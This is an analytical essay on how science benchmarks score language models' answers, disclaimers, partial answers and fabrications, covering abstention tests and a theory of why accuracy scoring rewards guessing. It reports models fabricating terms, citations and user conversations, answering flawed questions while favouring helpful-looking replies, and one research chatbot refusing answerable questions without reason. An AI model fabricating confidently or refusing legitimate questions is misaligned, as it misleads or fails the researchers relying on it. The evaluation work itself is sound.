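These are small models from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are only of historical interest. But the averages show a problem that affects any scale of this kind. Flan T5 has the highest average, but Llama 2 gave twice as many correct answers. Half of Flan T5's replies were wrong but on topic, and these earned 3 points each, or 150 of its 309 points. A model that got all 100 questions wrong but stayed on topic would average 3.00, which is higher than Llama 2's average.

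The scores are labels in a rough order, but averaging them treats the step from nonsense to an irrelevant reply as equal to the step from a partially correct answer to a correct one. If every kind of wrong answer scored 1 point, Llama 2 would average 2.38 and Flan T5 1.91.

The order of the bottom three labels is also questionable. The scale gives a plausible wrong number a 3 and nonsense a 1, even though the wrong number is more dangerous. A reader may believe it, but can recognize nonsense and ignore it.

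Acharya and colleagues noticed the problem with averages and ranked the models by the number of correct answers, as in an Olympic medal table. This puts Llama 2 first and Flan T5 third, but it ignores all other answers unless two models tie. The full counts are therefore more useful than either ranking.

### Partly right, and "I don't know"

Thirty of the questions need several correct items. For example, a full answer to the question about the three main subatomic particles must name the proton, neutron and electron. Acharya and colleagues gave an answer 5 only if it included every required item, and 4 if some were missing. Their example of a 4 is a reply with two of six items, and a reply with five of the six would get the same score.

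The rules don't cover replies that mix right and wrong items, such as "proton, neutron and photon". These would presumably also get 4, so a reply that combines a partial answer with a fabrication would have the same label as one that is merely short. The aerospace taxonomy of Martin-Boyle and colleagues would distinguish the two.

A disclaimer is even harder to classify. If a model replies that it doesn't know how many neutrons uranium-238 has, the reply isn't even partially correct. It could count as "incorrect but related", although it makes no incorrect claim about uranium. A strict grader might give it 2 or 1 because it contains no physics.

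The number of points given for a disclaimer can greatly change a model's average. Llama 2 averaged 2.90. If it had given a disclaimer in place of each of its 63 wrong answers, its average would have been 3.64 with disclaimers at 3 points, 3.01 at 2 points and 2.38 at 1 point. Under the strictest reading, replacing 63 false or useless replies with honest ones would have lowered its average by about half a point.

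Acharya and colleagues don't mention any disclaimers, so the models probably gave few. They report that Flan T5 left a couple of replies empty, but don't say what score those replies received.

Fabrications have no label of their own either. Llama 2 often made up new questions and answered those. It also invented multiple-choice options, sometimes all wrong, and wrote conversations between users with the names of real Twitter accounts. In a conversation about how photons interact with matter, one imaginary user lists four interactions and wonders what the others are. Another gives a longer list, and someone then complains that the answer is too long. A reply like this could contain enough correct physics to earn a 4.

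### NuclearQAv2

Grading by experts is slow, so *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) automates it. The test has 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 are yes/no or true/false, 206 need a number and 283 need a few words. The numerical questions are exercises from the textbook. Experts wrote some of the yes/no questions, and a language model wrote the rest, along with all the questions that need a few words.

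The five labels have become two, correct and incorrect. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't capture partly correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models.

| Model | Yes/no | Numerical | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 |
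| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that models do well at factual recall and much worse at calculation. This doesn't follow for the best models, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the numerical ones. A model that could answer 60% of the yes/no questions and guessed the rest would score 80%. With its scores corrected for guessing, gpt-oss-120B did better on the calculations than on the facts.

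Mistral 7B did worse than guessing on the yes/no questions, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain its score. The instructions required answers in a particular typesetting format, which a small model could easily have got wrong, as the specialist models in MSQA seem to have done.

The scoring of numerical answers can give very different replies the same "incorrect" label. One question is how much natural uranium it takes to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. The expected answer is 200 kg, and the program accepts any number within 15% of that (170–230). It gives no credit to a reply it can't parse as a number. An admission of ignorance ("I don't know"), a badly wrong number ("5") and the right answer with its unit ("200 kg") would therefore all score zero.

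A partial answer also can't be identified here. The amount of natural uranium needed depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which isn't given in the question. For fuel enriched to 3%, it is about 199 kg if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 and about 158 kg if it contains 0.1%. A careful engineer would state the assumption, but the prompt requires a number without units or reasoning.

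The published settings for numerical questions stop the model's output at the first full stop, which would cut "0.25" to "0". Since the scores are high, probably either most of the answers are whole numbers or the researchers ran the test with different settings.

### From multiple choice to open questions

Results from the wider power industry show how much the form of a question can affect the score. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), an American non-profit whose members include many electricity companies, tested models on more than 2,100 questions written by 94 experts, covering 35 subjects from power generation to distribution. Leading models scored 83–86% on the multiple-choice version. When models had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points, and the top models scored 46–71% on the expert-level questions.

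The slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give scores for four models. Harder questions count for more in these scores, and the models could search the web in both versions.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 67 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 64 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 63 | 25 |
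| Grok 4 | 88 | 52 | 36 |

All four models score about equally well on multiple choice but not on open questions. Blind guessing explains little of the drop in scores. If each question had four options, a model could reach 88% by answering 84% of the questions correctly without guessing and picking at random on the rest, so guessing would add only about four points. The options probably help more by cueing the right answer or letting the model rule out wrong ones.

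Some of the fall may come from the choice of questions. EPRI's announcement describes the two versions as containing the same questions, but according to a graphic EPRI (2026) published in March, only a subset was rewritten in open form. If that subset was harder than average, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the format.

EPRI summarizes the fall as a loss of accuracy, which doesn't separate disclaimers, partial answers and fabrications. Multiple-choice questions with one correct option don't allow partial answers, so some of the new failures could be answers that were right but incomplete. Newer models still generally do better on multiple choice, according to EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, which EPRI updates as it tests them.

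### Sorting wrong solutions by cause

Zhang, Gan and colleagues collected the problems in MatSciBench from ten textbooks, and 946 of the problems have worked solutions. In the October 2025 version, they read incorrect solutions from the models by hand to learn why the models got problems wrong, and identified five kinds of error.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Problem comprehension | Misreading the question, dropping a given fact or adding an unsupported assumption |
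| Domain knowledge | Recalling or applying a scientific law, concept or formula incorrectly |
| Solution strategy | Choosing an approach that can't reach the answer, or skipping a necessary sub-problem |
| Calculation | Getting the algebra, arithmetic or units wrong when the plan and formulas are right |
| Hallucinated content | Inventing data, processes or physical relations that are neither in the question nor accepted science |

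Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled the wrong solutions to text-only problems. For each one, it received the question, the textbook's solution and the model's attempt. It could also choose "code implementation", for mistakes in the programs that some models wrote, or "other". Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the models under test, so it labelled some of its own mistakes. The question of how far to trust such labels applies to human graders too.

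Errors of domain knowledge and comprehension were the most common, ahead of calculation errors, and hallucinated content was the rarest. The order was similar across the models. Letting models write and run Python code reduced calculation errors, but asking them to check and revise their own work did not reliably reduce any kind of error.

None of the categories fits a disclaimer. An answer containing "I don't remember the formula" would probably be classified as "other", along with correct solutions that the automatic marking had rejected. It could also be classified as "domain knowledge", even though the model had not misstated anything. The instructions discouraged disclaimers by telling the model it was a renowned professor and asking for a final answer in a box.

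The low rate of hallucination in MatSciBench partly reflects how the benchmark defines it. A false formula stated with confidence is a fabrication, but MatSciBench counts it as hallucination only if the labeller thinks the formula was invented. If the labeller thinks it is an incorrect version of a real formula, it counts as a domain knowledge error, though the solution may look the same in both cases.

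### Counting only the first error

A wrong solution often contains several errors but gets only one label. Zhang and colleagues assign the label according to the first error, but the labelling instructions also allow it to be based on the error with the largest effect on the answer, which may come later.

One worked example shows what the rule leaves out. The question gives the radius of a silicon atom and asks for the number of atoms per nanometre along the diagonal of the crystal's repeating cube. DeepSeek-V3 answered 8.55, about four times the correct value of 2.14.

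DeepSeek-V3 first used a formula that made the edge of the cube half its true length, which doubled the result. Zhang and colleagues classified the solution under domain knowledge for this reason. But DeepSeek-V3 then wrote that, "upon closer inspection", there are two atoms along each half of the diagonal, when there are two along its whole length. This doubled the result again. Correcting only the first mistake would give 4.27, still twice the right value.

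The label therefore covers only one of the two errors. Both are about crystal structure, so the category is reasonable here, but the first-error rule can undercount some kinds of error. Suppose that, of 100 wrong solutions, 10 only invent a constant, while another 20 misread the question and then invent a constant. The rule would count 10 hallucinations, although 30 solutions contain one.

This rule favors errors that tend to come early. A solver usually reads the problem, chooses a formula and only then puts in the numbers, so misreadings and wrong formulas get counted ahead of bad arithmetic and invented constants. This may be part of why comprehension and domain knowledge errors ranked highest.

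The rule makes some sense because one wrong value in a calculation can make every later line wrong, and counting each line as a new error would be misleading. But it would be better to also count any later errors that would remain if the first were corrected.

### Gaps the model admits and gaps others infer

A disclaimer, even an unwarranted one, at least warns the reader immediately. In MatSciBench, someone who has the correct answer assigns the "domain knowledge" error label afterwards, so the person who asked the question would have received only a confident wrong number.

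The diagnosis can also be wrong about which facts the model got right. In the silicon problem, Zhang and colleagues blame a misremembered fact about how the atoms touch. Yet in its next step, DeepSeek-V3 correctly wrote that the distance between neighbouring atoms is a quarter of the cube's diagonal, which is enough to work out the right edge length. The model didn't correct its mistake even after calculating a distance of 0.117 nanometres, equal to the radius of one atom, although the centres of two touching atoms must be two radii apart.

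*KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean-language tests, sorts wrong responses into 13 error types. These separate cases in which a model lacks or misremembers the necessary knowledge from cases in which it has the knowledge but applies it wrongly. The silicon solution has elements of both. None of the types is for admissions of ignorance. Missing and invalid answers share one type, which accounts for 262 of the 5,808 wrong responses.

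A web-search experiment in MatSciBench also suggests that "domain knowledge" covers more than missing facts. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write a search query for each problem and gave it a summary of up to five results. The model then misunderstood fewer questions but made no fewer knowledge errors, though the summaries should have reduced these if it had simply lacked facts. The researchers suspect that the searches often failed to find useful material. Many of the knowledge errors may also have been failures to apply facts the model already had, which a search would not fix.

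Other studies infer missing knowledge from even less evidence. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), GPT-4o sorted wrong answers to questions about images of materials and attributed more than 60% to "lack of material knowledge", a category that includes misunderstanding a concept as well as not knowing it. *CMPhysBench* (2025), which covers physics calculations, had to leave Grok 4 out of its error analysis because the model didn't show its reasoning, without which the cause of a wrong answer is hard to identify.

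*CompMat-Bench* (2026) is more careful. In its tests, AI agents ran materials simulations with professional software. In nine runs involving chromium nitride, the program's output contained a clear sign that something was wrong, but the agents carried on without changing the settings. The paper speculates that scientists learn to spot such signs through practice and rarely write them down, so models see few examples in training. This is plausible, but an agent could also know what the warning meant and fail to look for it. Asking the same agent directly about the warning would help show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to check.

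### Why calculations and explanations fail differently

Cheung and colleagues found disclaimers, partial answers and fabrications in written explanations, while Zhang and colleagues found misreadings, wrong formulas and bad arithmetic in the same broad field. Much of the difference comes from what the questions asked for.

A calculation has a series of steps leading to one answer, and a textbook solution shows what those steps should be, so a reader can find where an attempt went wrong and name the kind of step that failed. Leaving something out usually makes the final number wrong, so an omission is classified as a faulty strategy or a dropped fact. For instance, one attempt to find the composition of a copper–platinum alloy defined the alloy's density in terms of the volume of its cubic unit cell, then substituted that density into the formula for the volume, which only returned the original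 volume. Zhang and colleagues classified this as a strategy error.

An explanation has no fixed order of steps and often no arithmetic. It can omit a condition and still be otherwise true, so it makes sense to classify some explanations as partial answers. The writer can also say which part they don't know.

Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the substantive errors on problems with images in the 2026 version of MatSciBench came from misreading data in figures, a kind of error that can't occur in a text-only test.

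A single answer can also fall on both sides of the boundary. In another MatSciBench problem, the task is to find the "rate" of a reaction from two constants. The textbook defines this as 1 divided by the time the reaction takes to get halfway, which gives 0.0269 per second. DeepSeek-V3's answer treated "rate" as the speed at a given moment. It correctly derived a formula for that speed and included a note that the reader could put in a specific time if the question supplied one.

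Zhang and colleagues classified this reply under problem comprehension. It doesn't match the textbook, and even at the halfway point the model's formula gives 0.0186 per second. But the question as printed includes neither the textbook's definition nor a time. An expert reading the reply as an explanation might well have called it a partial answer with a warranted disclaimer.

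## Questions that have no right answer: Arctic science, faulty premises and invented terms

Nearly all the questions in the studies so far have answers, so a model's mistakes on them can't show whether it would abstain from a question it shouldn't answer. Three studies from 2026 tested this directly. One removed the right option from multiple-choice questions about the Arctic, another used science questions with a hidden flaw, and the third asked about invented terms. A fourth study left out a detail needed to answer the question.

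### Removing the right option

ArcticAbstain, the test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, has 194 questions, each about a finding from a different research paper. Every question comes in two versions. The first offers the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the second, another wrong answer replaces the right one, so abstaining is the only correct choice. Eight models answered each version three times.

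The test needs both versions because a model that always abstained would get a perfect score on the second without noticing that the right answer was missing. The abstention rate with the right answer present measures the model's general caution, and the increase when that answer is removed measures how often the model recognizes its absence. Pairing also keeps the topic and difficulty the same, which is hard to do with separate sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a similar design for linguistics puzzles, deleting one example from each.

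The last column of the table is an estimate based on the published accuracy scores.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present (%) | Abstained, right answer removed (%) | Increase (points) | Chose the right answer when present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 11.1 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 6.2 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 10.8 | 45 |
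| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 57 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 58 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 52 |

General caution ranged from 0% to 63%, but removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 points. Only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Sonnet 5 abstained about half the time with or without a right answer available, so a user can infer almost nothing from its abstentions about whether there was one.

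A model can detect that the right answer is missing only if it could have identified that answer, so removing the right answers can't be expected to raise its abstention rate by 100 points. Sol chose a wrong answer about 42% of the time when the right one was present. If it picked at random among the four answers whenever it couldn't identify the right one, it must have guessed on about 56% of the questions and could identify the answer to about 43%. Its abstention rate could therefore have risen by about 43 points, but rose by only 1.9. The same rough calculation for Astra gives a possible rise of about 33 points, three times the actual one. Even the most responsive model seems to have missed most of the removals it could have detected.

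The study counts every abstention as false if the right answer was among the options. Some of these abstentions were probably warranted, because the model may not have known the answer. When GPT-6 Astra answered a question that included the right option, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 52–70% for the other models. It was similarly cautious and accurate on the satellite questions in EarthRecord. Asking the Arctic questions again without the option to abstain, as Ling and colleagues did with logic problems, would show how many of Astra's abstentions were unwarranted.

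*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) raises the same problem with AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench has no separate label for answerable questions that are too hard for the model.

No Arctic scientist checked the ArcticAbstain questions. Language models picked the findings, wrote the questions and options, and compared them with the papers, and the error rate is unknown. If one of the "wrong" options is defensible, the second version of the question still has a right answer after the intended one is removed, and a model that chooses it is marked down. If the intended answer is wrong, removing it doesn't change whether the question has a right answer. Both kinds of mistake would make the tested models look less responsive to the removal than they are.

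### Questions the models had already solved

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, avoided the problem of missing knowledge by looking only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run. They removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and deducted a point for a wrong choice.

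All nine models still chose wrong options on some of the questions they had solved, so not knowing the answer can't explain these failures. The rate was 8.6% for Qwen3-8B, 10.2% for GPT-5, 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano.

Sonnet 5 abstained from about 80% of the mathematics questions it had solved, a far better result than its 2.5-point increase on the Arctic questions would suggest. One likely reason is that a model can work out a mathematical answer and see that it isn't listed, but has to remember an Arctic finding. The instructions also matter. When Kim and Jung didn't warn Gemini 3.0 Flash that all the options might be wrong, its failure rate on solved questions rose from 9.1% to more than 31%.

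How a test lets models abstain can also change its results. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made some reading-comprehension questions unanswerable by removing their answers, then compared two formats. In the first, models matched five questions to a shared list of answers and could leave a question unmatched. In the second, each question had its own options, including "none of these". All eleven models answered fewer unanswerable questions in the second format, but ten of them also declined more answerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from answering 28% of the unanswerable questions to 12%, and from declining 14% of the answerable ones to 27%. Abstention rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

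### Science questions with a hidden flaw

The Arctic questions are sound even when the right option is missing. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on FaultyScience, a set of 15,808 flawed science questions. About 100 students supplied the questions, which contain natural-looking mistakes, and two annotators judged each one. Contradictions account for 36% of the flaws, nonsensical content for 28%, missing information for 25% and false statements for 12%. Both annotators considered 2,610 of the questions flawed, while only one objected to each of the others. The 1,000 test questions come from the 2,610.

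One question states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks how enthalpy, a measure of the energy in a material, applies to metallurgy. Quenching hardens steel by cooling it rapidly, while tempering makes it less brittle by gently reheating it. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the mistake. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 pointed out that the two processes are different.

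The table shows how often four models identified the flaw under three sets of instructions.

| Model | Asked to answer (%) | Asked to answer or explain what prevents an answer (%) | Asked whether the question has a problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

These are old models, so the percentages may be quite different for current ones. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models usually had the knowledge to spot a flaw but didn't use it when answering. They read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 had recognized a problem only when asked. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, as in a subtraction problem about a deck with 543 clubs. In about 25%, it answered only the part that made sense, as it did with enthalpy.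 About 12% seemed to come from a preference for a helpful-looking reply over an objection.

The true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. All the test questions are flawed, so a model that always said "yes" when asked whether a question had a problem would score 100% in the last column. The study doesn't report how often the four models found fault with sound questions, and asking about a problem may encourage them to find one.

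The scoring of ordinary answers is also strict, and it fails some replies that would satisfy most teachers. To pass, a reply must point out the flaw in the question and not go on to answer a corrected version. One question asks how many bits a hexadecimal digit needs and offers the options 1, 2 and 8. Ahn and colleagues list a model's reply of "4" as a failure, although it is correct. They also fault a reply about how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill, although it stated its assumption that a pool holds 200,000 litres.

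The researchers then trained Qwen to decide first whether to examine a question or answer it. After training on its own earlier judgements, it identified 67.8% of the flaws when simply asked to answer, up from 10.8%. A version trained on GPT's judgements identified 42.7%. It chose to examine 54% of the flawed questions, but also 32% of the questions in one standard reasoning test and 20% in another, which were presumably sound. It usually answered those questions anyway, so the false alarms did little harm.

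### Terms that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, found a similar gap when they asked models about 62,411 invented terms and names. Their software made each one by replacing about half the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry", for instance, became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, books and academic papers. A model graded the replies, and any reply that didn't abstain counted as a fabrication.

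Six small open models answered questions about the full set. The table shows the percentage of replies counted as fabrications, with a separate column for terms based on science glossaries.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked what it means, science terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 9.6 |
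| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 36.0 |

Gemma 3 raises both averages a lot. Without it, they would be 10.2% and 22.8%. But all six models fabricated more often when the question assumed the term existed.

Jung and Gonen tested 15 other models on smaller samples, and some had an even wider gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted only 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but supplied a meaning for 35.0%. None of the models is newer than 2025. The researchers also noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, presumably because the search finds nothing.

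Counting every explanation of an invented term as a fabrication is a bit harsh. One of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explained the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be making a reasonable guess, though it should still mention that the term isn't established.

The models that abstained most on invented terms, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Their good results may therefore come partly from general caution, as in the Arctic test. Most of the models still abstained much more often on invented terms than on real ones.

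Some abstentions on real terms may also have been reasonable. The test asks when and where each thing originated, which makes little sense for many scientific terms. If a model replies that a concept has no particular place of discovery, the grader counts the reply as an abstention. Such replies made up a larger share of the abstentions on common terms than of those on invented ones.

Some replies with disclaimers still contained fabrications. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in about 17% of them. Mistral's reply to a question about an imaginary "Delta Air train crash" included a disclaimer that the crash was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. The researchers marked this description as made up.

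### Questions with a missing detail

In the fourth study, *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out the name of the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before scoring the replies.

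| Hypothesis | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates are at least 15 points higher on niche questions with a missing detail than on complete general ones | 67.2% against 28.9% | Yes |
| Models still sound sure when they are wrong | 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" | Yes |
| Every model does at least 10 points worse on niche questions than on general ones | Gaps of 21.0–25.1 points | Yes |
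| Identity affects replies: pronouns follow job stereotypes, experts and lay people get answers of different quality, and experts get fewer safety warnings | Pronouns followed stereotypes, but stated experts got answers about as long as a patient's and no fewer warnings than an anonymous user | Only the part about pronouns |

Comparing the two forms of the same questions is more informative than the first comparison, which changes the subject as well as leaving out the detail. Leaving out the detail raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, so the share of all replies that were wrong fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The share that were right fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Many right answers had become requests for more information, which is what a user should want.

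The wrong guesses are still a problem because they are hard to recognize. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions identified the person or thing the model had assumed, or indicated that something was missing. Models hedged their wrong answers about as often when the question was incomplete as when it was complete.

The label "niche" is misleading, because 34 of the 64 niche questions come from TruthfulQA, a test designed to trigger common misconceptions, and the other 30 are about clinical medicine or law. The third result therefore doesn't show that models do worse on obscure science. Also, 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the models weren't given.

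Both raters also scored many requests for clarification as incorrect answers at first. The mistake went unnoticed because the raters agreed with each other so often, and the researchers later had to relabel 247 replies as abstentions.

### How closely these resemble researchers' questions

Researchers don't seem to ask chatbots many unanswerable questions. In *From Queries to Criteria*, Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025) sorted 368 queries that astronomers had sent to a chatbot for exploring research papers. A third asked for specific facts, 7% were attempts to test the chatbot's limits, and 2% were about unresolved topics. The astronomers were trying out a new tool, so such tests may be rarer in everyday use.

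Over-abstention was a nuisance for these users. The chatbot often refused to answer without giving a reason, so they couldn't tell whether the question was off topic or the papers didn't contain an answer. One user asked for the typical radius of a cluster with a mass of 10¹⁵ suns. "Cluster" can refer to stars or galaxies, but only a galaxy cluster is that heavy, so an astronomer would understand the question. The chatbot didn't answer until the user worded it more carefully. A question that looks incomplete to a non-specialist may be clear to an expert, and a test that rewards asking for clarification has to allow for this.

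Missing details seem common in research questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 203 questions that three junior researchers had asked an AI research tool and later reworded. In 176 of them, the first version lacked information that the last one contained. The missing information was most often a technical term or the scope, such as a time period or place. Since the sample includes only reworded questions, the share of all research questions that lack such details is probably lower.

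When Wen and colleagues removed such details from benchmark questions, research tools' answers met the original need less well. In the two tools whose citations the researchers checked, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. The tools usually gave no indication that anything was missing. A vague research question may therefore lead to a well-sourced answer to a broader question, whereas a model can answer "Of which tribe was this chief?" only by guessing.

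Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.755 between abstention rates on invented terms and on rare real ones, compared with only 0.322 for common terms. Experts often ask about rare things, so testing a model on invented terms gives some indication of how it will treat their questions. But a rare term does have a meaning, and abstaining is a mistake if the model knows it.

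Recognizing a flawed question is also different from recognizing one's own ignorance. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that small models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but their confidence barely differed between wrong answers to sound questions and answers to questions with no right answer. The same was true of real users' questions with false premises. A model that learns to reject impossible questions may therefore be no better at admitting that it doesn't know the melting point of an alloy.

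The NASA scientists in the aerospace study mostly wanted more than a single fact. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that the largest group of the scientists' questions, 29 out of 188, asked for a critical evaluation of the research, such as whether its assumptions were justified. A good reply to such a question might answer most of it and admit ignorance about one point, but none of the four studies gives credit for doing both.

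## Why models guess, and how scoring changes it

Models in several of the studies above answered questions they should have declined, even when they could spot the problem if asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for this guessing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that developers then judge models by scores that reward guessing. *Nature* published the article in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

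Their opening example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?" In November 2025, GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A genomicist would probably have thought of the PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing genomes. None of the models abstained or asked which field the question came from.

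### False statements from error-free text

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can learn to produce falsehoods even from text without any mistakes, because writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

Suppose someone has to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half are valid statements from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from a finite list of plausible ones. A language model can do this job because it gives every statement a probability. If there are 1,000 possible errors, it accepts any statement with a probability above 1 in 1,000 and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model and any error-free training text,

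error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the difference between the share of training statements the model would accept and the share of its own statements it would accept.

The factor of two comes from how the test mixes its examples. The model wrongly accepts an error only when it writes that error with a probability above 1 in 1,000, but the same error makes up only 1 in 2,000 of the examples in the sorting test. The model also rejects some valid statements, such as birthdays it has never seen, because it gives them a low probability. If δ is small, it still writes about as many such improbable statements as the training text contains. Few of the possible improbable statements are valid, so most of the ones it writes are false.

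Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the two shares differed, the model could fit the training text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1, so the inequality would guarantee nothing. The result therefore applies to models that imitate their training text well, and it does not rule out removing the errors in later training.

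### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from the training text itself. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that "I don't know" also counts as valid. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the whole text. With a probability of at least 99%,

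error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the floor is about 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, and with 10,000 the correction terms are so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

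The rule behind this floor goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Similarly, the unavoidable errors are about facts the model has never seen, and the one-off facts are only used to estimate how many of those to expect. The proof in the article's supplement includes a model that memorizes every fact in its training text, including the one-offs. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the floor could hardly be any higher.

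Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This wording is slightly loose because the singleton rate is a share of examples, not of facts. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's, the rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The minimum error rate also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Experts ask about obscure facts much more often than the text mentions them, so a model could get a far higher share of their questions wrong.

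Many rare scientific findings resemble one-off facts. The article behind an MSQA question may appear in the training text once or not at all. Ensembl identifiers are even more like birthdays, since nothing about a gene reveals its number. But other findings follow patterns, and the assumption of random answers is too pessimistic for those. A chemist, for example, has some chance of guessing how a polymer's length affects its behaviour.

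Academic references fit the theory less well. Other papers, websites and CVs repeat them, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have long been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give a similar explanation for mistakes in counting letters, which happen partly because models process text in chunks of several letters.

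### When a guess pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues think fabrication persists because developers use accuracy to choose models and training methods. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

If errors are penalized, guessing doesn't always raise a model's expected score. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − L(1 − *p*) if it answers. This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call *t*.

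In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35.

| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer (*t*) | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 |
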